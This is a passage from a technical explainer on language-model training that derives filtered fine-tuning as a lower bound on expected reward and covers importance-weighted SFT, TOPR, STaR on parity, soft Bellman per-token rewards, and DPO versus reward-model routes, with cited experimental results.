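Changes during reinforcement learning may explain this. The models trained with $\beta = 0.5$ began with the most varied output, but their entropy collapsed in the early steps and their answers became much shorter, so they lost most of that variety before it could help much. The models with the tail penalty or the bonus for plausible alternatives kept a steadier entropy, and their answers lengthened gradually. Still, some of the variety seems to have survived in the largest model. After 1,000 steps, the 20-billion-parameter model with $\beta = 0.5$ had the lowest average accuracy but the best chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, at 68.0%, compared with 67.5% for $\beta = -0.25$ and 65.6% for cross-entropy.

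## Fine-tuning on solutions selected by their final result

A reward for matching a given text counts every other wording as a failure, including other correct solutions. In many maths and programming tasks, a program can instead check the final result, however the model reached it. The simplest way to train with such a check is to have a model write many solutions to each problem, discard those with a wrong final answer, and fine-tune on the rest with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This needs no reinforcement learning software. Developers often repeat the cycle with the improved model.

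The idea is older than language models. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Dayan and Hinton (1997) and to the reward-weighted regression of Peters and Schaal (2007), which fits a robot's controller to its own past actions, weighting each action by its reward. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. The paper already described the filter as a 0/1 reward in a policy gradient, with two approximations. The model takes its most probable token at each step instead of sampling, and training takes several gradient steps on the same batch.

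*CUA-Master* (2026) still uses this method to train agents to operate a computer, fine-tuning on trajectories that have passed verification. Each round adds new trajectories to the old ones and restarts from the same base model to avoid drift. When performance plateaus, training switches to reinforcement learning with rewards based on execution results. Both stages depend on whether the agent completed the task, which raises the question of what reinforcement learning adds.

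### A lower bound on the expected reward

Let $\mu$ be the sampler, the fixed model that wrote the solutions, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, which starts as a copy of it. A solution $y$ has reward $R(y) = 1$ if it passes and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is an average over the current model's solutions, but multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ turns it into an average over the sampler's:

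$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\right].$$

This step, known as importance sampling, requires that the sampler could have written anything the current model can write. Next comes the inequality $x \ge 1 + \log x$, which holds for every positive $x$ because the curve of the logarithm lies below its tangent at $x = 1$. With the ratio of the two probabilities as $x$,

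$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. Failed solutions drop out because their reward is zero. What remains is the average log-probability of the passing solutions, multiplied by the sampler's pass rate. Maximising it is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss on the kept solutions, so filtered fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Zhu and colleagues started from this bound in their analysis of dynamic fine-tuning. It needs rewards of zero or more, since a negative reward would reverse the inequality.

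The gradients show how close the two objectives are:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right], \qquad \nabla J_{\text{bound}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

While the model still matches the sampler, the ratio is 1 for every solution and the gradients are equal, so the first update of filtered fine-tuning is a true policy-gradient step. After that, the ratios move away from 1 and the bound loosens, so later updates are no longer true policy-gradient steps.

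Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequence with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the right lever always gives a reward of 1. The sampler pulls each equally often, so the kept data contain two right pulls for every left one. If the model pulls right with probability $r$, its expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5r$, and the bound is $0.75 + 0.5\ln(2r) + 0.25\ln(2(1-r))$.

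| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Both columns start at 0.75 with the same slope. The bound peaks when the probability of pulling right is two thirds, which is the share of right pulls in the kept data. Fine-tuning stops there with a reward of 5/6, although always pulling right would earn 1.

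The random payout matters in this example. A checker always gives the same text the same mark, so a model that perfectly fitted the kept solutions to one problem would always pass that problem. But a language model uses the same parameters for all problems, and much of what it learns is habit. A habit that leads to the right answer on half of the problems is rewarded inconsistently, like the left lever, and filtered fine-tuning preserves some of it.

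### Reweighting the kept solutions

Qin and Springenberg's remedy is importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT). It multiplies the loss on each kept solution by $q(y)/\mu(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. Applying the same inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$ gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] + C',$$

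and this bound becomes exact as $q$ approaches $\pi_\theta$.

Suppose that the model in the lever example has reached $r = 2/3$ and that $q$ now matches it. The weights are then 1.33 for right pulls and 0.67 for left ones. Multiplying their 2:1 ratio by the 2:1 ratio of right to left pulls in the data gives 4:1, so the next target is $r = 0.8$, then 0.89, and so on towards 1. A model that drew fresh pulls and filtered them after every round would follow the same path, so the weights have the same effect as resampling but don't require generating new pulls.

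Weighting solutions this way tightens the bound but adds noise. The ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a 1,000-token solution whose tokens had each become 1% more probable would get a weight of about 21,000. In practice, Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth the weights, which keeps training stable but loosens the bound again.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces that other researchers had selected for quality and diversity. The middle column shows ordinary fine-tuning with the model forced to think longer when it answers.

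| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, forced to think longer | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.4 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 60.6 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three of them. On the first AIME 2025 exam, the model card by Qin and Springenberg gives 53.3 for iw-SFT and 60.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, a loss of one problem in 15. These differences are too small to establish an advantage.

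The experiment also departs from the derivation. The paper names Google's Gemini Flash as the source of the traces. Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities, so they used the starting model in place of $\mu$. The weights therefore measure how far the model has moved since training began rather than its distance from the sampler.

Their simulated robot tasks give clearer results. A policy for a kitchen robot scored 37.0 before fine-tuning on a small selection of the best recordings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 45.6. Sampling better recordings more often raised it to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. The gain from the weights is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 4 to 6 points). On walking tasks, the weights helped most with recordings of mixed quality, raising one score from 66.2 to 75.8, and made almost no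 difference with expert recordings. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu and colleagues compared iw-SFT with their own method on language models and found that it trained similarly but ended with lower scores.

### One reward for the text or one for each token

Qin and Springenberg call the reward behind supervised fine-tuning sparse, meaning that a complete sequence gets a single reward, and so does *GFT* (2026). *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues instead that supervised fine-tuning contains a dense reward, with a separate value for every token. The choice of description makes no difference to the training, because giving the whole solution one reward produces the same gradient as giving that reward to each of its tokens.

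The per-token description requires a discount factor of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, each token would be weighted by the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. If every token in a 100-token solution earned a reward of 1, the first token would get a weight of 100 and the last a weight of 1, whereas supervised fine-tuning weights them equally. The dense reward in *Beyond Imitation* differs because it varies from token to token. The paper extracts it from the model after fine-tuning and uses it for further training.

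### What failed solutions contribute

Filtering throws away every failure. The cost depends on whether the solutions still come from the current model, as a sample of four can show. Suppose that a model can write only four solutions to a problem, A, B, C and D, each with probability 0.25, and that the sample contains each of them once. A and B pass, while C and D fail. Adding the gradients for A and B on the logits, computed as in the Canberra example, and dividing by the sample size gives

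$$\tfrac14\big[(1, 1, 0, 0) - 2\,(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)\big] = (0.125,\ 0.125,\ -0.125,\ -0.125).$$

Like the wrong cities in that example, C and D lose probability even though training never uses them. If training instead keeps all four solutions and subtracts a baseline of 0.5, the model's pass rate, then passes count +0.5 and failures −0.5, and the result is the same four numbers.

The two rules give the same update here because the sample is balanced. In other samples of four, their updates would differ, but the averages would still agree as long as the current model writes the solutions. In that on-policy case, discarding failures is equivalent to using a baseline of 0, and its only drawback is higher variance.

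Suppose next that training has moved the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and continues with the same four solutions. The data are now off-policy, and the rules give different updates. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of these rules, TOPR, which adapts the basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, to old data. TOPR gives passing solutions their full weight and multiplies the weight of each failing solution by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, capped at 1. For C and D this ratio is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The table gives the upward push on the logit of each passing solution. The logit of each failing solution gets an equal downward push.

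| Rule | At the start | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the expected reward | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| iw-SFT, with $q$ equal to the current model | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Failures at −0.5, without correction | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| TOPR | 0.125 | 0.065 |

Unlike filtered fine-tuning, which slows down too early, penalising failures without a correction never slows down. It keeps lowering the probabilities of C and D after they are almost zero, and because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, the objective has no maximum. The problem corrects itself in on-policy training because the model stops writing solutions it has learned to avoid.

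Le Roux and colleagues express the cost of filtering as a change in the objective. With rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting a baseline $c$ changes the loss on the sampler's data to

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_0(\theta) - c\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The gradient of the KL divergence is zero when $\pi_\theta = \mu$, so a baseline does not change the expected gradient on-policy. A baseline of −1 turns rewards of 1 and −1 into 2 and 0, which removes the failures from the reward term, and adds the KL divergence to the loss. Dropping the failures is therefore equivalent to penalising them while pulling the model back towards the sampler. That pull makes filtered fine-tuning stable, but it also limits how far the model can improve without new samples.

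The experiments trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using 16 of the model's own solutions per training problem and no fresh samples during the run. Penalising failed solutions without correction raised accuracy at first, but the model eventually wrote mostly unusable text. Training only on passing solutions was stable but reached much lower accuracy than TOPR. Most of TOPR's advantage came from problems that the model had solved rarely or never.

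Accuracy peaked when passes made up 10 to 20% of the effective training data, whereas filtering makes them 100%. In a later experiment with repeated rounds, the team drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first passing solution and filled the batch with failures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. This method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, a harder set of problems, where the model produced few passes and each was valuable.

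### Hard problems, lucky answers and repeated rounds

Filtering also affects how much each problem counts in training. If developers pool all the kept solutions, a problem with a pass rate of 0.8 supplies eight times as many as a problem with a pass rate of 0.1. This weighting matches the expected reward, but *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) points out that the hardest problems then contribute little to the gradient, so a model trained with STaR may fail to learn to solve them.

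Averaging over the kept solutions within each problem before combining problems changes how much each problem counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the average gradient over successful solutions is the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, each problem's pass-rate gradient is multiplied by $1/p$, the same one-over-probability factor that next-token training applies to tokens. The factor is smaller when the number of samples is finite. *RL2ML* (2026) describes an estimator that divides by the number of successes and skips problems without any. With four samples per problem, its multiplier is $(1 - (1-p)^4)/p$. At $p = 0.1$ this is 3.4 instead of 10, because about two times in three none of the four solutions passes.

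When the solutions come from a dataset, every problem has a correct solution, however hard the problem is for the model. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning then gives mastered and unsolved problems the same coefficient of 1. It proposes subtracting the model's current pass rate from this coefficient, which shifts the weight towards unsolved problems.

Checking only the final result also lets some bad reasoning through. In the arithmetic problem from the first section, the model sometimes opens with "4 + 5 = 9" and still arrives at 17. Repeated rounds tend to remove such answers, because each round multiplies the odds between two approaches by the ratio of their pass rates. The correct opening passes 80% of the time and the wrong one 10%, so one round multiplies the odds of the correct opening by 8, from 1.5 to 12, which raises its probability from 60%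 to 92%. A second round raises the odds to 96, or 99%, provided the pass rates stay the same. They would change if the model simply memorised the lucky answer, since the wrong opening would then always pass. *RL-STaR* (2024) proves a similar result under simplified assumptions, showing that wrong steps can enter the training data but are less likely to as the rounds go on.

### Learning parity from rare worked solutions

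The same arithmetic explains a case in which next-token prediction fails and a short stretch of reinforcement learning succeeds. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the parity of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1. The parity is the product of the bits, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even. A fraction $\ell$ of the training texts include a long solution that gives the running product after each bit. For the bits −1, +1, −1, this solution is −1, −1, +1. The other texts give only the final answer, which is +1 in this example.

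Long solutions are much easier to learn than direct answers because each step only multiplies the previous result by one more bit. Giving the answer at once is hard because changing any single bit reverses it, so using only some of the bits is no better than guessing. Theorists believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn to do this.

Cross-entropy training makes the model reproduce the frequencies in the data. With $\ell = 0.25$, it therefore writes a long solution a quarter of the time, and these solutions are always correct. Otherwise it writes a one-token guess, which is correct half of the time. Its accuracy when sampling is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$.

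Accuracy is worse under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A long solution begins with the first bit, $x_1$, and so do half of the guesses, so $x_1$ has probability $(1+\ell)/2 = 0.625$ and greedy decoding chooses it. The model must then continue or stop. The probability of continuing is

$$\frac{\ell}{(1+\ell)/2} = \frac{2\ell}{1+\ell} = 0.4,$$

so greedy decoding stops and offers the first bit as the parity of all of them, which is no better than a coin toss. Continuing becomes the likelier choice only when $\ell$ exceeds 1/3.

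We now fine-tune the model on its own solutions, keeping only those with the correct final result. Long solutions always pass this filter and short ones pass half of the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution, as in the two-lever example. The table shows the share of long solutions in the model's output, assuming the model fits the kept solutions and still can't compute parity in one step.

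| Share in the original data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% |

Starting from 25%, it takes one round to exceed the threshold of 1/3, and starting from 5% it takes four. Greedy decoding then produces the long solution every time, and accuracy rises to 100%. The answers grow longer because long answers pass more often, without any explicit reward for length.

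Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a chain of linear predictors trained with STaR, using a checker that requires every step to be right. The number of training steps grows only polynomially with $d$, as long as the share of long solutions is not exponentially small. Transformers trained from scratch behaved the same way. With 50 bits and $\ell = 0.25$, greedy accuracy was still at chance after more than 10 million training sequences, then rose to 100% within a few reinforcement learning updates. STaR, REINFORCE and GRPO (which compares several answers to the same prompt) all worked, even with a check of only the final token, except that STaR with this check was unstable at a high sampling temperature.

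Each STaR round in the proof is next-token prediction on a new mixture of texts. Anyone who knew in advance that the long solutions were the useful ones could have repeated them in the original dataset until their share passed 1/3. Reinforcement learning increases their share by using the marks on final answers instead of this prior knowledge. The model had already learned the method before reinforcement learning began. Since 62.5% of its sampled answers were right, a majority vote over many samples would already have given the correct parity.

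Selection can't help if the model has not learned the long format. In some parity runs, reinforcement learning began too early, and the models never learned to find the parity. In multiplication of 5-digit numbers with $\ell = 0.25$, greedy accuracy was close to 0 before reinforcement learning and climbed rapidly during it. But on 7-digit numbers with $\ell = 0.1$, the model had not learned from the worked solutions in any of three runs, so there were no correct solutions to select.

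Tsilivis and colleagues tested a pre-trained model, Llama 3.2 3B, by fine-tuning it on GSM8K with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning, which here also rewarded the right format, then quickly brought it up to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions in every example. Accuracy kept rising after that, and the model's answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Doubling the odds of one known format can't produce these changes, and Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on its pre-training.

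## Finding the per-token reward inside an imitation-trained model

Filtered fine-tuning uses a reward to produce text to imitate. One can also start with a model trained only to imitate text and compute a reward for every token under which that model is already the best policy. This requires a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't push the policy towards a single answer, because under an ordinary reward, a model that writes "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time can at most tie for best.

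### Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the reward for each token that the policy draws. Improbable tokens earn a larger bonus, and the average bonus in a context is the entropy of the policy there. The aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(r(s_t, a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

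A coefficient $\beta$ usually sets the size of the bonus. It is 1 here to keep the formulas short.

Take an answer of one token first. Let $Z = \sum_b e^{r(b)}$ and $p^*(a) = e^{r(a)}/Z$, so that $r(a) = \log p^*(a) + \log Z$. Then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \log \pi(a)\big] = \log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $p^*$ and its total is $\log Z$. If the reward for "big" exceeds the reward for "large" by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, the best policy writes "big" 60% of the time.

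In a longer answer, a token also determines what can follow it. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total of rewards and bonuses from context $s$ onward, with a value of 0 once the answer has ended. (In the first section, $V$ was the chance of passing.) Let $Q(s, a)$ be a token's own reward plus the value of the context it leads to. The two quantities define each other:

$$V(s_t) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s_t, a)}, \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) + r(s_t, a_t).$$

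Together these make up the soft Bellman equation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, $V$ would be the largest $Q$. The soft version is close to the largest $Q$ when one token is far ahead, and exceeds it when several tokens are nearly as good. The one-token argument, with $Q$ in place of $r$, gives the best policy:

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

A token's log-probability is therefore its long-run value minus the value of the context. Substituting the definition of $Q$ gives the reward:

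$$r(s_t, a_t) = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

In a language model with a softmax output, a token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. The logits can therefore serve as $Q$ and the subtracted term as $V$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From r to Q* that every language model is optimal for some per-token reward. That reward need not be a good one, since a model trained on wrong answers is optimal for a reward that favours wrong answers.

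### Three completions

Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, each two tokens long: A then C, A then D, and B then E. Their weights are 6, 2 and 2. The last token's reward is the logarithm of the completion's weight, and the first token's reward is 0. The best policy then generates the completions with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

We solve the equations backwards from the end. After A, the remaining weights are 6 and 2, so $V(A) = \ln 8 = 2.08$. After B, only a weight of 2 remains, so $V(B) = \ln 2 = 0.69$. The value of the prompt is $\ln(8 + 2) = 2.30$, so A's probability is $e^{2.08 - 2.30} = 0.8$. A itself earns no reward, and its advantage over B comes entirely from what can follow it.

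We can also drop the weights and train a model with cross-entropy on text in which the completions occur 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The model learns to write A with probability 0.8, and C after A with probability 0.75. Training used no rewards, but the model's first-token probabilities match those of a policy that accounts for later rewards.

This look-ahead sums the weights of all the continuations rather than searching for the best one. If A led to two completions with a weight of 3 each and B led to one with a weight of 5, A would get 6/11 of the probability, although the most probable completion begins with B.

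### Moving reward between steps

You can't tell from the trained model where the original reward was, because the model's log-probabilities also work as per-token rewards. Since the probabilities sum to 1, using their logarithms as rewards makes $V$ zero in every context and leaves the best policy unchanged.

| Completion | Reward on the last token only | Log-probabilities as rewards |
|---|---|---|
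| A, C | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | −0.22 − 0.29 = −0.51 |
| A, D | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 | −0.22 − 1.39 = −1.61 |
| B, E | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 | −1.61 + 0 = −1.61 |

Each total in the last column is lower by 2.30, the value of the prompt, so the differences between completions stay the same. This is a case of potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the context, with a value of 0 at the end of the answer, and set

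$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The added terms cancel over a full answer, except for $-\Phi$ of the prompt, which is the same for all answers. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Setting $\Phi = V$ turns the end-only reward into the log-probabilities. Setting $\Phi(A) = 5$ and $\Phi = 0$ everywhere else would give A a reward of 5 and subtract 5 from the reward of the token after it, again without changing the best policy.

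Demonstrations therefore determine the recovered reward only up to shaping. A low recovered reward on a token may mean the token is bad, or that the chosen $\Phi$ has moved a penalty there from another token. The log-probabilities are a natural choice of reward because they equal $Q - V$, each token's advantage in the entropy-regularised problem.

Moving reward between steps without changing the policy also depends on $\gamma = 1$. With the end-only reward and $\gamma = 0$, A and B would each get a probability of 0.5 at the first step. With log-probabilities as rewards, they would get 0.8 and 0.2 even at $\gamma = 0$, because the first token's reward already includes the value of what follows.

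### Per-token rewards from preferences

Rafailov and colleagues derived these relations for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. In their setting, a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ accompanies the entropy bonus. The recovered reward, again up to shaping, is

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

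DPO sums these terms over each answer and uses a logistic loss to make the preferred answer's total higher than the other's. Both answers start from the same prompt, so the prompt's unknown value cancels. Although the labels compare whole trajectories, DPO fits a sum over tokens. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the formula can represent any per-token reward up to shaping.

Researchers examined whether the individual per-token rewards mean anything. They had a 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts, score two summaries of a post about a job offer. The correct summary mentioned an offer of 38k for an entry-level position, and the researchers altered the other to say 250k for a management position. The rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is only one example, and the pattern may not be stable. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked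 a related token-level credit through training and found that only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Rafailov and colleagues got broader evidence from beam search, which looks for high-probability text by keeping several partial answers at once. If log-probabilities act as rewards, this is also a search for high reward. Using five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, as often happens when a search exploits errors in a learned reward.

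### Imitation as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. One method, inverse soft Q-learning, searches directly for $Q$. Without an extra penalty on the reward, and with $\gamma = 1$, it maximises

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_1)\Big].$$

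The sum is the total reward that $Q$ implies for the expert's answer. $V(s_1)$ is the most reward any policy could collect starting from the prompt, counting the entropy bonus. The method therefore searches for a reward under which the expert does as well as possible relative to that maximum.

*Beyond Imitation*, by a team at Monash University, proves that this objective is the SFT objective. Adding and subtracting the value of each context gives

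$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

since all the other values cancel and the last one is 0. For the completion A, C, the reward of 1.79 minus the prompt's value of 2.30 is −0.51, which equals $\ln 0.6$. The discount factor is 1 here, whereas the preceding section needed 0 to describe SFT with per-token rewards. There the reward was a fixed weight on each token's gradient, while here training infers the reward.

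The team then used the recovered reward for further training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model that maximises their sum learns to stop early. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 cost 1.05, and twenty cost twice as much. The team therefore subtracted the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s, a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

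A token earns a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more probable. The theorem does not imply that training on this reward improves the model, because the SFT model is already the best policy for its own recovered reward with the entropy bonus, and the subtraction produces a different reward. In effect, the new stage pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it.

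The experiment used four base models and 100,000 pairs of prompts and answers from the Open-Orca collection. After SFT, each model generated its own answers to the same prompts and trained on the recovered reward with REINFORCE and $\gamma = 1$. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers to test prompts with those of its SFT version, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives the results on Arena-Hard, the benchmark with the hardest prompts. The middle version adds up the same rewards and assigns the total to the last token.

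| Model | Per-token reward | Same total at the end | Without subtracting the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 48.1 |

Across this and two other benchmarks, the full method won between 55.2% and 66.8% of comparisons. Without the subtraction, 11 of the 12 win rates fell below 50%, as expected from the bias towards short answers. Some of the gain may not come from the recovered reward, since GSIL, an existing self-imitation method that uses the demonstrations together with the model's own output, won between 53.3% and 61.0%.

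Comparing the first two columns helps show how often to give a reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the two versions differ only by the rewards that came before each token, which act as a baseline and leave the expected gradient unchanged. Per-token rewards can then help by reducing noise, which is consistent with the small differences on three of the models. Mistral's gap is much larger, at 10.9 points, and the gap was similar on the other benchmarks.

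Shaping also affected results, although it doesn't change the best policy. When the Monash team put the value terms back into the reward, win rates fell by 1.8 to 8.9 points. A likely reason is that SFT doesn't determine these values. As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding the same number to all the logits in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes $V$. Cross-entropy training doesn't correct such shifts, so the values can jump from one context to the next and make the updates noisier.

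### Look-ahead in next-token models

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, reach the soft Bellman equation from the rules of probability, without starting from rewards. An energy-based model gives a complete answer one score $R(x, y)$ and sets its probability to

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{R(x, y')}}.$$

The energy is $-R$. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. If the score is a sum of per-token rewards, summing out the tokens one at a time, from last to first, gives the same values as in the three-completion example. Blondel and colleagues prove that this is a one-to-one correspondence between per-token rewards and logits. The correspondence holds without a discount below 1, because answers end and no context occurs twice in the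 same answer.

Converting logits to rewards takes one pass over the answer, but converting rewards to logits requires a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Cross-entropy training avoids this sum because the frequencies in the data already reflect it. Blondel and colleagues prove that both kinds of model reach the same minimum loss on a given distribution of text if each can represent any function, so teacher forcing loses nothing in this ideal case. In their experiments on models small enough to compute the sums exactly, the two losses reached the same minimum and stayed close throughout training.

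The theorem is relevant to a dispute over whether next-token prediction is short-sighted. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue that it makes a model commit to one token at a time without exploring several continuations, and spend the same amount of computation on easy and hard tokens. Blondel and colleagues reply to an earlier version of this criticism that a model at the minimum of the loss already has look-ahead, so any failure must come from not reaching that minimum.

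Both positions can be right. The loss does not reward short-sightedness, but a network still has to compute the value of all possible futures from the text so far, which can be too hard. In the parity problem, the loss is lowest for a model that always states the correct parity, yet networks trained on bare answers did no better than guessing. The available guarantee for imperfect models is also weak. Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the two models by twice the answer's length times the largest error in any logit. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, which allows the two models to produce very different text.

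They acknowledge that the logits must represent both the immediate reward and the value of everything that could follow. A model that scores finished answers only has to represent the reward.

### Checking and generating

If each policy corresponds to a reward, it seems wasteful to learn a reward first and then train a policy on it. Yet many developers do this with human preferences, fitting a reward model to labelled pairs of answers and using it to score new answers from the language model. DPO instead trains the language model on the pairs directly. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs did, and new answers sampled from the language model add none.

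*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) proves that both routes lead to the same policies if the optimisation is exact and the reward models cover the same functions as the policies' summed log-probabilities. The paper then compares the routes on summaries of Reddit posts. For the indirect route, the language model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair for the DPO loss. Both routes used the same starting model, human labels, loss and hyperparameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs.

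| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| New pairs, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| New pairs, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A second pass over the human-labelled pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2, so extra training steps don't explain the gap.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an answer can be simpler than writing one, just as checking a filled-in sudoku is much easier than solving an empty one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the labelled pairs may be enough to learn a good checker but too few to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well under this simple checker, which rules out most other policies. In terms of the soft Bellman equation, the reward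 model learns $r$ from the scarce human labels, and training on fresh samples works out $V$, which takes computation but no more labels.

Three experiments support this account. In the first, the language model wrote up to 25 summaries and a reward model chose one. Reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave almost the same results, while a larger language model wrote clearly better summaries. Judging summaries seems to need a smaller network than writing them.

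The other two experiments removed the difference in difficulty between checking a summary and writing one, and the benefit of the reward model nearly vanished. With summaries of only two words, DPO on the labelled pairs scored 21.9%, and new pairs raised this to just 23.2%. In the last experiment, the labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary the model reproduces in the right order. Checking a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference can copy it out. DPO scored 0.354, new pairs gave 0.352, and a second pass over the old pairs gave 0.358.

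Swamy and colleagues also tested five other explanations, including an inherent benefit of fresh samples and easier optimisation, and found evidence that none of them fully explains the results. Their own explanation fits all the results, but these come from small models and one kind of task. The two-word test also changes more than the difficulty of writing, because early mistakes in a shorter summary can affect fewer later tokens.

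## Imitating an expert over long sequences

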